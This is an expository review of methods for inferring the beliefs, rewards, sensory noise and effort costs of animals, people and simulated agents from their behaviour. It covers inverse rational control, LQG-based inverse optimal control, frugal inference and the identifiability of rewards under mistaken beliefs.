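The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published the reviews of Kwon and colleagues' paper. One reviewer called it "clever and elegant" to solve the policy problem just once, because joint estimation usually leads to a nested search that is slow and poorly constrained. But the same reviewer thought that recovering the parameters of simulated agents was a necessary first step, not a sufficient one. Neuroscientists had already explained behaviour in the firefly task with a simpler Bayesian model, and the reviewer wanted the new method either to predict held-out data better or to predict them equally well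 and explain more. Kwon and colleagues replied that the simpler model is a special case that their method would recover trivially, and the reviewer accepted this. Two of the three reviewers still called the paper borderline, mainly because it had no data from real animals.

*Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022) reported the first application to real data, from monkeys that steered with a joystick. The fitted model captured their behaviour. When the experimenters made the controls behave unexpectedly, the monkey changed how much weight it gave to what it saw, which is sensible because an animal that no longer knows what its joystick does can't rely on its own commands to work out where it is. According to the model, the monkey also valued targets straight ahead more than targets to the side.

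Joint estimation has to rule out other explanations for the result about side targets. A monkey might neglect them because turning is tiring, or because it loses track of its position when it turns, and neither would mean that the reward itself was worth less. Chen's model can represent these alternatives because it includes action costs and assumed noise. But the published account is a conference abstract with no parameter intervals or comparison with a simpler model, so it is hard to tell how firmly the data exclude them.

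Pitkow told Cashin-Garbutt in 2021 that his group was also applying the method to worms, mice and humans, but could not yet compare the species because their tasks differed. *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* notes that an experimenter can tell human participants which strategy to use, or ask them afterwards which one they used. An analyst could therefore check whether the method finds an assigned objective in agents that were not built to fit the model. For the monkeys in that study, the researchers instead simulated two objectives, keeping position errors small and keeping velocity errors small, and looked for their signatures in the animals' movements.

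*Computational elements of natural vision*, a 2025 review, recommends this kind of inverse modelling for everyday visual behaviour. In one of its examples, people watch two locations for brief events whose probability changes from moment to moment. The picture contains no cue for when to look from one location to the other. Their eye movements depend on what they currently believe about each location, just as the forager's trips between the boxes depend on what it believes about each box.

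All these applications depend on which family of agents the analyst chooses. Daptardar and colleagues point out that the best-fitting agent is rational by construction, and that a good fit to real data doesn't show that the animal belongs to the family. They advise giving the modelled agent further false assumptions where the fit requires them. Wu and colleagues, for instance, suggest that an animal might superstitiously think two independent food sources are linked. But every addition makes it easier to find an internal model that makes any behaviour look rational. Pitkow accepts that we cannot assume agents behave rationally, and says that apparent irrationality may only mean that we haven't found the right reason. A claim that an animal is rational given its beliefs therefore needs a test outside the data used for fitting, such as a prediction of what the animal will do when the task changes.

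### Looking for the inferred beliefs in the brain

Neural activity offers another such test. In *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2020) first infer an agent's beliefs from its observations and actions alone, then ask how its neural activity represents those beliefs, how that activity changes over time, and how it leads to actions. The question about change is the most demanding, because a large population of neurons contains so many patterns that some combination will probably track almost any slowly varying quantity. A chance match is less likely to also change as the inferred internal model requires, for example by rising at the right speed after the forager empties a box. In Baylor College of Medicine's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts*, Pitkow says that if the modelled thoughts and the brain's representations of them run in parallel,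 the researchers can be more confident that they have captured the computation.

The researchers demonstrated the analysis on an artificial neural network, which Pitkow describes as a "brain", rather than on an animal. They trained the network on a foraging task, recovered its internal model and reward function from its behaviour, and found the corresponding dynamics in its activity. This shows that the analysis works when every unit is visible and a solution exists.

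Comparing beliefs with neural activity also requires what Pitkow calls a linking hypothesis, an assumption about how activity encodes a belief. Neurons might represent a probability, its logarithm, or random samples from a distribution. Consider the two foragers who both press on every fourth step. When they press, the one with the true rates puts the chance of food at 44% and the one with mistaken rates puts it at 51%. If activity could be any increasing function of belief, an analyst could not distinguish the two from recordings made during the wait, because both beliefs rise until the press. The analyst would need to compare moments that the forager reaches by different routes, such as a long wait with a discouraging colour and a short wait with an encouraging one. Food can seem more likely at one of these moments under one internal model and at the other moment under the other model,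 and then the same activity cannot be an increasing function of both beliefs.

Recordings from real monkeys suggest that the approach is plausible, but they don't fully test it. *Dynamical latent state computation in the male macaque posterior parietal cortex* (2023) describes monkeys that steered by optic flow to a hidden target. The researchers could decode the distance to the target from neurons in the parietal cortex, and the decoded distance predicted how well a monkey did on individual trials. In *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques*, the researchers recorded wirelessly from the prefrontal cortex while the animals walked about freely. They found a compressed representation of the task that predicted the monkeys' next choices better than the true task variables did, as one would expect if the monkeys acted on their own version of the task.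 But both studies started from variables that the experimenters had defined. A stricter test would first infer the beliefs from behaviour and then look for those same beliefs in the recordings.

Eye movements may provide an easier way to check the inferred beliefs. Kwon and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, who found that primates' gaze during virtual navigation reflects how their beliefs change.

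### When thinking has a price

Up to this point the agent may have the wrong internal model, but it makes the best possible use of its observations under that model. Real brains and small robots may find this too expensive. Olivos-Castillo, Schrater and Pitkow (2025), in *Frugal inference for control*, consider an agent that pays for every bit of information its belief contains about the world. It minimises the expected sum of

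$$s_t^\top C_s\,s_t+a_t^\top C_a\,a_t+C_n\,I(s_t;b_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the deviation from a target state, $a_t$ is the movement, and the mutual information $I(s_t;b_t)$ measures in bits how much the belief reveals about the state. They solve the problem for linear dynamics with Gaussian noise, a case for which control theory has an exact solution when information is free.

When information is cheap or mistakes are costly, the agent still follows Bayes' rule exactly. Past a certain price it changes to a cheaper kind of inference that deliberately leaves some uncertainty unresolved, and then there is no longer a single best strategy. A small example can be worked out by hand. Let the state drift by random steps and respond one for one to the agent's movements,

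$$s_t=s_{t-1}+a_{t-1}+w_t,\qquad o_t=s_t+v_t,$$

where both noises have a variance of 1, movement is free and $C_s$ is 1. If a bit costs less than about 1.39, the agent does best to use everything it sees, and its rule is $a_t=-0.62\,o_t$. If a bit costs 2.77, two rules are equally good:

$$a_t=0.5\,a_{t-1}-0.5\,o_t\qquad\text{and}\qquad a_t=-0.5\,a_{t-1}-0.5\,o_t.$$

Under either rule, the average squared deviation is 2, compared with 1.62 for the full Bayesian, and the belief carries 0.5 bits instead of 0.69 bits. The average squared movement is 1 in each case. But the two agents behave quite differently, because one repeats half of its last movement while the other reverses half of it.

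Olivos-Castillo and colleagues found two frugal strategies for a cart that balances a pole, but infinitely many for a hovering drone, because the number of equally good strategies becomes infinite when an agent can move in more than one dimension. The strategies range from those the researchers call skeptical and serene, which discount new observations and correct errors gradually, to credulous and reactive ones, which trust each observation too much and keep changing direction. The drone's strategies performed equally well in the simplified world for which they were computed, but the skeptical and serene combination was very sensitive to slight changes in the drone's mass and arm length.

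The inverse problem is harder when thinking takes effort. Two animals may have the same objective, the same knowledge of the world and the same aversion to mental effort, and still behave differently, so an analyst who compares them will look for a difference in belief or desire that isn't there. Agents that save effort on inference also move more forcefully, either to keep the state from wandering, so there is less to track, or to make up for the errors that result from doing less inference. An analyst who assumes that thinking takes no effort will conclude that these agents find movement easy or care a great deal about staying on target.

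Worse, Olivos-Castillo and colleagues show that the way a frugal agent combines evidence can look like perfect Bayesian inference under a mistaken model of the world. The skeptical agent seems to believe in a volatile environment with little random noise, and the credulous one in stable oscillations with a lot of it. Inverse rational control is designed to infer such mistaken beliefs, but these agents know the true dynamics and distort them to save effort.

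In the small example, the analyst could notice a problem. The agent that reverses its movements updates its estimate as if the old state vanished at every step, leaving only its last movement and fresh noise. An agent that believed this would not move at all, since any movement would only take the next state away from the target. The agent therefore updates by one model and plans by another, whereas inverse rational control assumes that it uses a single internal model for both. A fit that restricts the agent to one model should therefore fail to match some of its behaviour, unless the model family has a spare parameter, such as an odd reward, that can absorb the discrepancy.

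Even if the analyst records every observation and action, the scale of the agent's beliefs stays ambiguous. An agent that believes it is twice as far from the target, but responds half as strongly to each unit of distance, moves in the same way. Olivos-Castillo and colleagues resolve this ambiguity charitably, by choosing the scale that makes the agent's estimates least biased.

Raising the stakes can distinguish an agent that simplifies its inference to save effort from one that has a false model. When deviations from the target are penalized heavily enough, the first agent returns to full Bayesian inference and its apparent mistake disappears, while the second keeps making it. Caplin and Dean similarly infer the disutility of attention from how accuracy changes with the prize. The experiment has to be short, though, because higher stakes also give an agent with a false model more reason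 to correct it.

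## How are sensory noise and effort costs separated in continuous movement?

A woman tries to keep a mouse cursor on a faint blob that drifts at random across a screen, but she always trails slightly behind. She may see the blob so poorly that she needs several glimpses to be sure it has moved, she may see it well but find quick movements tiring, or she may believe it moves less than it does and dismiss much of its real movement as flicker. The same question arises with monkeys that neglect fireflies to the side, but she corrects her course dozens of times a second, so a few minutes of tracking contain thousands of small decisions. Engineers and movement scientists use the term inverse optimal control for inferring the causes of behaviour from such a record.

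### The linear-quadratic-Gaussian model

Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, describe the tracker with the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) model. It assumes that the world changes by linear rules, that costs are quadratic and that all noise is Gaussian. The state $x_t$ lists the positions of the blob and the cursor, and the action $u_t$ is the hand movement. The state changes according to

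$$x_t=Ax_{t-1}+Bu_{t-1}+V\epsilon_t.$$

The matrix $A$ carries the old state forward, $B$ adds the effect of the movement, and $V$ scales the random disturbances, which include both the blob's drift and her motor noise. She sees the state only through sensory noise, whose size $W$ sets:

$$y_t=Cx_t+W\eta_t.$$

Her objective is to minimise the expected value of

$$J=\sum_t\big(x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t\big),$$

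where $Q$ penalises the distance between blob and cursor and $R$ penalises effort. Because the cost is quadratic, a distance of two units is four times as bad as a distance of one.

The best way to form a belief in this model is the Kalman filter. She predicts the new state as $\tilde x_t=A\hat x_{t-1}+Bu_{t-1}$, then corrects the prediction by a fraction $K$ of her surprise at what she sees:

$$\hat x_t=\tilde x_t+K(y_t-C\tilde x_t).$$

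The best action is a fixed multiple of the estimated state, $u_t=-L\hat x_t$. Unlike most POMDPs, this one has an exact solution that can be computed. By the separation principle, $K$ and $L$ both depend on the dynamics, but only $K$ depends on the noise and only $L$ depends on the costs.

### Three trackers with the same lag

A stripped-down version shows how far that separation helps an analyst. Let the blob move by a random step with a standard deviation of 1 at each moment, and let the tracker always know where her cursor is. Her sensory noise has variance $\sigma^2$, she believes the blob's steps have standard deviation $q$, and a movement of one unit costs $r$ times as much as a distance of one unit. Solving the model gives

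$$K=\frac{2}{1+\sqrt{1+4\sigma^2/q^2}},\qquad L=\frac{2}{1+\sqrt{1+4r}}.$$

Here $K$ is the share of each surprise that she accepts as real, and $L$ is the share of the estimated distance that she covers at each step. The formulas for $K$ and $L$ have the same form, so sensory noise slows her estimate in the same way that effort cost slows her hand.

Dana has poor eyesight and doesn't mind effort. Eli sees perfectly but dislikes moving. Fern sees fairly well but thinks the blob's steps are half their true size. If the blob suddenly jumps, all three cover the same share of the jump on average.

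| Tracker | Sensory noise variance | Effort cost | Believed step | Jump covered after 1, 2 and 3 steps | Random wobble of the cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 6 | 0 | 1 | 33%, 56%, 70% | 1.10 |
| Eli | 0 | 6 | 1 | 33%, 56%, 70% | 0 |
| Fern | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 33%, 56%, 70% | 0.55 |

The last column gives the standard deviation of the cursor around the path that the blob's movements alone would produce. Dana's cursor wobbles because her hand follows her errors about where the blob is. Eli's reluctance delays his cursor but adds no randomness. Exchanging the values of $K$ and $L$ leaves the average response unchanged, so an analyst has to look at the wobble to tell poor sight from reluctance.

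Motor noise can spoil this. Suppose Eli's hand slips at random by about 0.82 units at each step. Write $b_t$ for the position of the blob, $c_t$ for that of the cursor, $v_t$ for Dana's sensory error and $m_t$ for Eli's slip. Then

$$c_{t+1}=\tfrac23c_t+\tfrac13b_t+\tfrac13v_t\ \text{ (Dana)},\qquad c_{t+1}=\tfrac23c_t+\tfrac13b_t+m_t\ \text{ (Eli)}.$$

Dana's sensory error divided by three also has a standard deviation of 0.82, so the two equations are the same, and we could not tell the two people apart however long we recorded them.

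The equivalence is exact only because Dana has no effort cost and Eli has no sensory noise. In someone who has both, a sensory error passes through the estimate and then the movement rule, so its effect on the cursor builds up gradually, whereas a slip of the hand shows at once and fades as the person corrects it. The time course of the wobble therefore contains information about both handicaps. This information gets weaker as either handicap gets smaller, because the person comes to resemble Dana or Eli.

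Changing the task gives firmer evidence. If a fainter blob doubles the variance of Dana's sensory noise, she covers 25% of a jump in the first step, while Eli still covers a third if he can see the blob well. If instead the blob's steps become twice as large and both know it, Dana's share rises to 55% and Eli's stays the same. Tripling the reward for accuracy raises Eli's share to a half and leaves Dana's unchanged.

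### How the analyst filters the tracker

The analyst knows where the blob and the cursor were but not what the tracker saw or thought. Her next movement depends on her current estimate, which depends on everything she has seen so far, so the likelihood is a product of predictions from the whole past:

$$p(x_{1:T}\mid\theta)=p(x_1\mid\theta)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t},\theta).$$

To compute it, the analyst treats the true state and the tracker's estimate of it as one larger system,

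$$\begin{bmatrix}x_t\\ \hat x_t\end{bmatrix}=F\begin{bmatrix}x_{t-1}\\ \hat x_{t-1}\end{bmatrix}+G\,\omega_t,$$

in which each moment depends only on the one before. For a proposed $\theta$, the analyst works out $K$ and $L$, which determine $F$ and $G$, and starts with a Gaussian guess about the tracker's estimate. The larger system then predicts the next state and the next estimate together. The analyst records how probable the actual next state was under this prediction, uses that state to revise the guess about her estimate, and repeats the cycle to the end of the recording.

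So the tracker runs a filter over the state of the world, and the analyst runs one over that state and the tracker's estimate jointly. Suppose the tracker covers half the distance she estimates at each step. If she moves her cursor by 2 units, she probably thinks the blob is 4 units away. The more motor noise she has, the less a single movement reveals about her estimate. The same method can handle false beliefs, because $x_t$ can follow the true dynamics while $\hat x_t$ follows the dynamics the tracker believes in.

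### What people's tracking shows

The classical way to measure how precisely someone sees positions is to show two blobs one after the other, ask how their positions differ, and repeat this hundreds of times. Tracking is much quicker and less tedious, but researchers who analysed it with a Kalman filter alone estimated sensory noise to be well above the classical measurements.

That analysis uses an ideal observer, a model that leaves out the hand and assumes the cursor shows the current estimate of the blob's position. An analyst who fitted it to Eli, whose hand slips, would wrongly conclude that he had poor eyesight like Dana's. Straub and Rothkopf compared it with three richer models. The optimal actor has motor noise and some uncertainty about where its own cursor is. The bounded actor also has an effort cost. The subjective actor can, in addition, be wrong about the size of the blob's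 steps and believe that the blob has a velocity that persists from one moment to the next. That belief can make the cursor overshoot and turn back, whereas poor sight and reluctance in the stripped-down model only make it late.

They first checked parameter recovery with 200 simulated subjective actors. After two minutes of tracking, the 95% interval for sensory noise ran on average from 0.8 to 1.3 times the true value. In simulations they cite of a classical task, 800 trials, or about 20 minutes, gave an interval from 0.6 to 1.6 times the true value. Models without effort costs overestimated sensory noise when fitted to simulated trackers that had those costs. The ideal observer overestimated it most because it also leaves out motor noise.

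The human data came from three people who had done both tasks with the same blobs, at six levels of contrast. Straub and Rothkopf fitted one effort cost and one level of motor noise per person across all contrasts, and let only the sensory noise vary. This is sensible, since a fainter blob should affect how well people see it and not how tiring it is to move. But the assumption could fail if people give up on a blob they can hardly find.

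The ideal observer's and the subjective actor's estimates of sensory noise both correlated strongly with the classical measurements (above 0.88), but they were higher. At the five higher contrasts, the ideal observer's estimate was on average 3.46 times the classical one, and the subjective actor's was 2.39 times. At the lowest contrast, the ratios were 5.87 and 4.40.

The original publication gave much lower ratios for the higher contrasts, 1.73 and 1.20. In a *Correction* (2024), Straub and Rothkopf explain that their code had multiplied the classical measurements by $\sqrt2$ instead of dividing them. They say that no conclusion changes qualitatively, and the order of the models is the same. But the richer model now removes less than half of the excess over the classical measurement, rather than nearly three-quarters. Something besides motor noise, effort and the false beliefs in the model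 must account for the rest. Straub and Rothkopf suggest that the visual system may combine signals over longer periods when contrast is low. They also point out that different classical tasks often give different results.

The evidence that people differ from ideal observers is stronger. Straub and Rothkopf calculated the correlation between the blob's velocity and the cursor's at every delay. The curve from the simulated subjective actor had a correlation of 0.86 with the real curve, compared with 0.61 for the ideal observer. In a comparison of predictive accuracy that allows for extra parameters, the subjective actor received more than 98% of the weight for each person. The size of that margin depends partly on the assumption that noise is independent from one sixtieth of a second to the next, which the researchers admit is a simplification. According to the fitted model, two of the three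 people believed that the blob had a persistent velocity, which it did not.

The models did similarly well on other recordings. In one experiment, three people followed a target with a finger while the experimenters varied the size of its random steps, which is how Dana can be told apart from Eli. The subjective actor fitted two of them best, and the bounded actor with correct beliefs fitted the third best. When the researchers fitted the models to data from four of the five step sizes and predicted the fifth, the subjective actor predicted best and gave the most consistent estimates of sensory noise. It also did best for a person, two macaques and a marmoset who tracked moving patterns with their eyes.

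Separating these causes could matter in medicine. *Study protocol TransTAM* (2024), a plan for a clinical study of emotional disorders, draws on the tracking method to infer patients' motor variability, effort costs and beliefs. It cites evidence that people with major depression experience physical effort as more costly, and that anxious people make less variable movements. A depressed patient with good eyesight might therefore track slowly because of higher effort costs.

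### Noise that grows with the movement

In the LQG model, large movements are as accurate as small ones, but real motor noise grows with the command sent to the muscles. *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) includes this effect by adding terms of the form $\varepsilon_tC_iu_t$ to the dynamics, where the random number $\varepsilon_t$ multiplies the action $u_t$.

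The separation principle then fails, because the best movement now depends on motor noise, as the best aim did for the bean-bag thrower. Take a tracker who sees perfectly and has no effort cost, but whose movements scatter by a fraction $\kappa$ of their length. Her best share is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\kappa^2}.$$

If $\kappa$ is 0.5, she should cover only 80% of the distance at each step. An analyst who assumes constant noise would attribute her caution to an effort cost of 0.31, although her true effort cost is zero. He could discover the error from the scatter, which is larger after long movements than after short ones, but only if his model lets noise vary with the length of the movement.

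Schultheis and colleagues find the agent's $K$ and $L$ with an existing method that improves each in turn while holding the other fixed. They also approximate the analyst's likelihood, since a product of two Gaussian variables is not itself Gaussian. At each step, they replace the exact distribution with a Gaussian with the same mean and variance.

They tested this on a simulated arm reaching for a target, with costs for effort and for still moving or accelerating at the end. The typical error in the estimated costs, measured on a logarithmic scale, was 0.027. Treating the noise as constant, rather than growing, raised the error to 1.766. The error was still 0.702 when they set the constant noise to the true average, which nobody would know for a real person.

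In these tests they estimated only the costs and took the size of the noise as given, reasoning that movement scientists often measure noise well but know much less about the costs. The study therefore shows how badly a wrong account of noise distorts an inferred objective, rather than how well both can be estimated together. The only real recordings came from one rhesus monkey reaching from the centre of a workspace to targets around it. The model treated the hand's velocity and acceleration as hidden. Simulations with the fitted costs looked convincingly like the monkey's movements, but this doesn't confirm that the costs are correct.

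### Moving in order to see

In the LQG model, the tracker's uncertainty is the same whatever she does, so she never has a reason to move just to get a better view. People constantly act to get better information. *Computational elements of natural vision* describes walkers on rough ground, who slow down, take shorter steps and look more at the ground near their feet. In a visual search, it can be better to look between two promising places than directly at the more likely one. An analyst who ignored the value of information might wrongly attribute the walkers' slower pace to fatigue and the searcher's gaze to a preference for empty spaces.

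Straub, Schultheis and colleagues address this problem in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*. Their method allows non-linear dynamics, noise that depends on where the agent is, and actions that the analyst cannot record, such as signals to the muscles. It approximates the dynamics as linear around the path the agent took. The analyst can then find an approximately optimal movement rule in one pass and track the agent's estimate much as in the linear case.

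One of their tasks takes place in a partly dark room. The agent has to finish at a target, but it sees its own position clearly only near a light:

$$y_t=x_t+\sigma\,|x_{t,1}-5|\,w_t.$$

Here $x_{t,1}$ is the agent's horizontal position, the light is at 5, and $w_t$ is standard Gaussian noise. With $\sigma$ at 0.2, the agent misjudges its position by about 1 unit when it is 5 units from the light, and by 0.2 when it is 1 unit away. Its cost function penalizes effort and missing the target, and may also include a running cost $c\,(x_{t,1}-5)^2$ for being away from the light. An agent that goes to the light before turning to the target may therefore be trying to locate itself more accurately, or to reduce the running cost.

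The researchers simulated 100 paths of an agent with $\sigma=0.2$ and $c=0$, which had no preference for the light. Their method's estimates of both parameters were close to the true values. They compared it with maximum causal entropy, a standard technique that assumes the agent sees the state perfectly and that its actions vary because it randomises. This technique identified the right target but wrongly attributed to the agent a preference for the lighter side of the room, because its assumptions allowed no other explanation for the detour.

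An experimenter could test this explanation by making it equally easy to see everywhere in the room. An agent that made the detour to gather information would then go straight to the target, while one that preferred that side of the room would still make the detour.

In four other tasks, the method estimated two costs, motor noise and sensory noise together, from 50 paths for each of 100 simulated agents.

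| Task | Median relative error, new method | Median relative error, maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a jointed arm | 11% | 93% |
| Walking to a target | 31% | 199% |
| Pendulum | 12% | 221% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 41% | 382% |

An error of 41% is still large for comparing two people. The agents were all simulated and planned with the same kind of approximation that the analyst used. The researchers also expect the method to fail when a belief has several peaks, such as when an agent can't tell which of two similar corridors it is in. They warn that models with many parameters may have more than one solution.

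### People told what to aim for

In *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, the experimenters assigned an objective to some of the participants, who had to control a cursor that runs away from the centre of a screen unless a hand movement counteracts it. If $x$ is the position of the cursor and $p$ that of the hand, the cursor's velocity is

$$\dot x=\lambda(x+p),$$

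and a larger $\lambda$ makes the task harder. A trial succeeds if the cursor stays on the screen for six seconds.

A participant can succeed by keeping the cursor near the centre or by keeping it still wherever it is. With the cursor 3 centimetres to the right, a hand 3 centimetres to the left holds it still. To bring the cursor back, the hand has to move further left. If it moves to 4 centimetres and $\lambda=3$, the cursor returns at 3 centimetres per second. A participant who cares about position should therefore make larger hand movements relative to the cursor's, and let the cursor move faster.

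The researchers simulated both objectives with an LQG-family controller and trained a classifier on the typical size of the cursor's displacement and velocity in each simulated trial. On new simulated trials, it misclassified position control as velocity control 6.2% of the time, and velocity control as position control 5.5% of the time. They then tested it on 12 people, having told six to keep the cursor at the centre and six to keep it still anywhere on the screen. Although the classifier had been trained only on simulated data, its average classification for each person matched the instruction they were given.

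They then applied it to agents whose objective they didn't know. Six people, told only to avoid failing, varied in their preferences. One of the two monkeys appeared to control mainly velocity, and the other mainly position. The objective remained uncertain in many individual trials, perhaps because people and monkeys mix the objectives or switch between them.

Unlike the tracking studies, this approach doesn't estimate noise or effort costs. The researchers varied motor noise, delay and effort cost in their simulations and found that none of these could produce the difference in behaviour between the two objectives. An analyst who finds a feature of behaviour like this can infer the objective without knowing the noise. But the classifier covers only two objectives, so it will assign a monkey with a third to whichever of the two it resembles, or label it uncertain. The human test shows that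 the method can distinguish two aims that people adopt on request, but it does not show that untrained animals have either aim.

### When the analyst doesn't know the dynamics

In tracking and balancing tasks, the experimenter knows how the cursor moves because they programmed it, but the dynamics of a brain area that regulates its own activity are unknown. In *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations*, Geadah, Arbelaiz and colleagues (2025) study what an analyst can learn when both the dynamics and the costs are unknown. They simplify the agent's problem by assuming it sees its own state without noise, while the analyst has only noisy, partial measurements.

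If the agent has been running for a long time and is nowhere near the end of its task, an analyst can infer only the combined dynamics, $A-BL$, from its behaviour. These describe how the system changes with the agent's corrections included. Suppose that deviations from a target halve at every step. The deviations might persist if left alone, and an agent with an effort cost of 2 is correcting them. Or they might shrink by 20% a step by themselves, and an agent with an effort cost of 2.78 is correcting them less. More data of the same kind would not help the analyst tell these cases apart. If the costs and the effect of an action are known, Geadah and colleagues can calculate the uncontrolled dynamics from the combined ones.

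A known deadline helps because effort brings less future benefit near the end, so the agent changes its behaviour. In the example, if deviations are penalised as much at the end as before, the last correction leaves 67% of a deviation if deviations would otherwise persist, and 59% if they would shrink by themselves. Measuring the actions helps more directly, because far from the deadline the agent whose deviations would persist corrects half of each deviation, while the other corrects only 30%.

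## Does the agent want something odd, or misunderstand how the world works?

Greta comes home to a cold flat and turns the thermostat to 30 degrees. She may like having the dial at 30. Or she may believe, as many people do, that a higher setting heats a room faster, when in fact her boiler heats at one rate and the dial only sets the temperature at which it stops. Greta can feel exactly how cold the flat is, so sensory noise and hidden states don't explain what she does. The analyst has to work out both what she wants and what she thinks the dial does.

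Economists and machine-learning researchers have studied this case the most, because the agents in their data usually see the state. Below, $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability the agent assigns to that outcome.

### Three numbers for nineteen unknowns

Suppose the flat can be cold, comfortable or too hot, and Greta can set the dial to 20 or 30. With unlimited data, the analyst learns how often she chooses 30 in each state, which gives three numbers. Her choices depend on six rewards, one for each combination of state and setting, and on her beliefs about which state comes next. For each combination, her probabilities for the three possible next states must add up to one, so two of them are free, which gives 12 unknowns across the six combinations. With the discount factor, that makes 6 + 12 +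 1 = 19 unknowns.

Rawat and Rust make this argument with a general formula, which gives 22 unknowns here. The formula includes the probabilities that can be calculated from the others and leaves out one reward per state, but the conclusion is the same.

The count shows that a lot must stay open, but not what. Under the softmax rule, with the inverse temperature set to 1,

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a'),$$

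so behaviour reveals how much better one action is than another in the same state, and nothing else. If Greta chooses 30 on 88% of cold evenings, it is worth 2 more to her than 20.

To keep the sums short, let only the next hour matter. A flat that is comfortable in an hour is worth $w$ more to her than one that is still cold. She thinks that choosing 30 instead of 20 raises the chance of comfort by $d$, and she gets $t$ from having the dial at 30. The analyst then knows only that

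$$d\,w+t=2.$$

Greta thinks the chance of comfort is 80% with the dial at 30 and 40% with it at 20. She values comfort at 5 and doesn't care about the dial setting itself, so she prefers 30 by $0.4\cdot5+0=2$. Her neighbour Hugo has the same boiler and knows that the chance is 40% at either setting, but he values having the dial at 30 at 2. He therefore prefers 30 by the same amount, and the two behave identically.

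This trick works for any agent with mistaken beliefs. If $V(s')$ is the value the agent gives to the next state, define a new reward

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big]V(s').$$

Someone with correct beliefs and the reward $r'$ values every action exactly as the mistaken agent does. An odd reward can therefore reproduce the effect of any misunderstanding of the world. A misunderstanding can't always reproduce the effect of an odd reward, because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. If Hugo valued comfort at only 1, no belief about the dial could make setting it to 30 worth 2 more than setting it to 20.

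### Moving rewards around

Suppose the analyst somehow learns what Greta believes. Her reward is still ambiguous, and the algebra shows exactly how. In both of the models that lead to the softmax rule, the value of a state is

$$V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},$$

which is slightly more than the value of the best action, because it includes the agent's private bonuses or its liking for unpredictability. Now take any function $h$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

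$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')-h(s).$$

If the new value of each state is $V(s)-h(s)$, the new value of an action is

$$Q_h(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,[V(s')-h(s')]=Q(s,a)-h(s).$$

Putting this into the formula for the value of a state gives $V(s)-h(s)$, as assumed. The change subtracts $h(s)$ from the value of every action in state $s$, so the differences between actions stay the same, and so does the policy. This is reward shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Each step subtracts $h$ for the state the agent leaves and adds the discounted $h$ for the state it enters, so over any long path these terms cancel except for the first.

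With $h=5$ for a comfortable flat and 0 for a cold one, Greta no longer gets any reward for comfort. She gets a reward of 4 for turning the dial to 30 and 2 for turning it to 20. Her behaviour is the same as before, but she now appears to value the dial setting itself.

The average of $h(s')$ has to use her own beliefs. An analyst who used the true 40% for both settings would assign each a reward of 2 and predict that she chooses between them at random.

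### The reward that always fits

The most extreme choice is $h=V$. The reward then becomes $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, which is the logarithm of the choice probability. So an analyst can fit any record of behaviour perfectly by using $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ as the reward. For Greta on a cold evening, the rewards are about −0.13 for 30 and −2.13 for 20. The probabilities in each state add up to one, and the logarithm of one is zero, so every state has a value of zero and the agent has no reason to think about the future.

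In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that when a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning searches among rewards of this kind, it is equivalent to imitating the agent by fitting its policy directly. The reward therefore adds no information about what the agent is trying to achieve.

This matters when the environment changes. Every state still has a value of zero, so the logarithmic reward predicts the same choices whatever the actions now do. If someone disconnected the thermostat and told Greta, the logarithmic reward would still predict that she turns the dial to 30 on 88% of cold evenings.

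Rawat and Rust describe a similar failure from a 2018 study by Fu and colleagues. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk by a method whose reward depended on the dynamics of its original body. When the researchers disabled two of its legs, the robot failed completely. A second method estimated the reward and a shaping term separately, and the damaged robot learned to crawl using that reward.

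### Assuming that beliefs are correct

The usual way to reduce the number of unknowns is to assume rational expectations, which here removes the 12 that describe beliefs. If Greta's flat warms up equally fast at both settings, the analyst wrongly concludes that she likes having the dial at 30, as Hugo does. If the landlord then explains how the boiler works, the analyst expects no change, but Greta starts choosing between the settings at random.

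Economists often defend the assumption by saying that people learn from experience, but Greta may never learn from hers. The flat eventually warms up every time she turns the dial to 30, and she would discover that 20 works just as fast only if she tried it often enough to compare.

The assumption of rational expectations can also be easy to miss. Some newer methods learn directly from recorded sequences of state, action and next state, without estimating transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still make the assumption, because they treat what happened next as what the agent expected.

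Even when an agent's beliefs are correct, its behaviour alone does not determine the discount factor or the shaping function. Analysts often choose a discount factor instead of estimating it. Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 that, under rational expectations, analysts can identify it from the data if the rewards satisfy certain restrictions. Yao and colleagues showed in 2024 that analysts can identify both the discount factor and the rewards by observing experts with different planning horizons.

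### Fixing one reward in every state

Once the analyst knows the beliefs and the discount factor, three policy numbers have to determine six rewards. Economists often close the gap by assuming that they know the reward of one action in each state, which they call the anchor action. If $a_s$ is the anchor in state $s$, then

$$V(s)=r(s,a_s)-\log\pi(a_s\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a_s)\,V(s').$$

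There is one such equation for each state and one unknown value for each state, and because $\gamma$ is below 1 there is exactly one solution. The other rewards follow from

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

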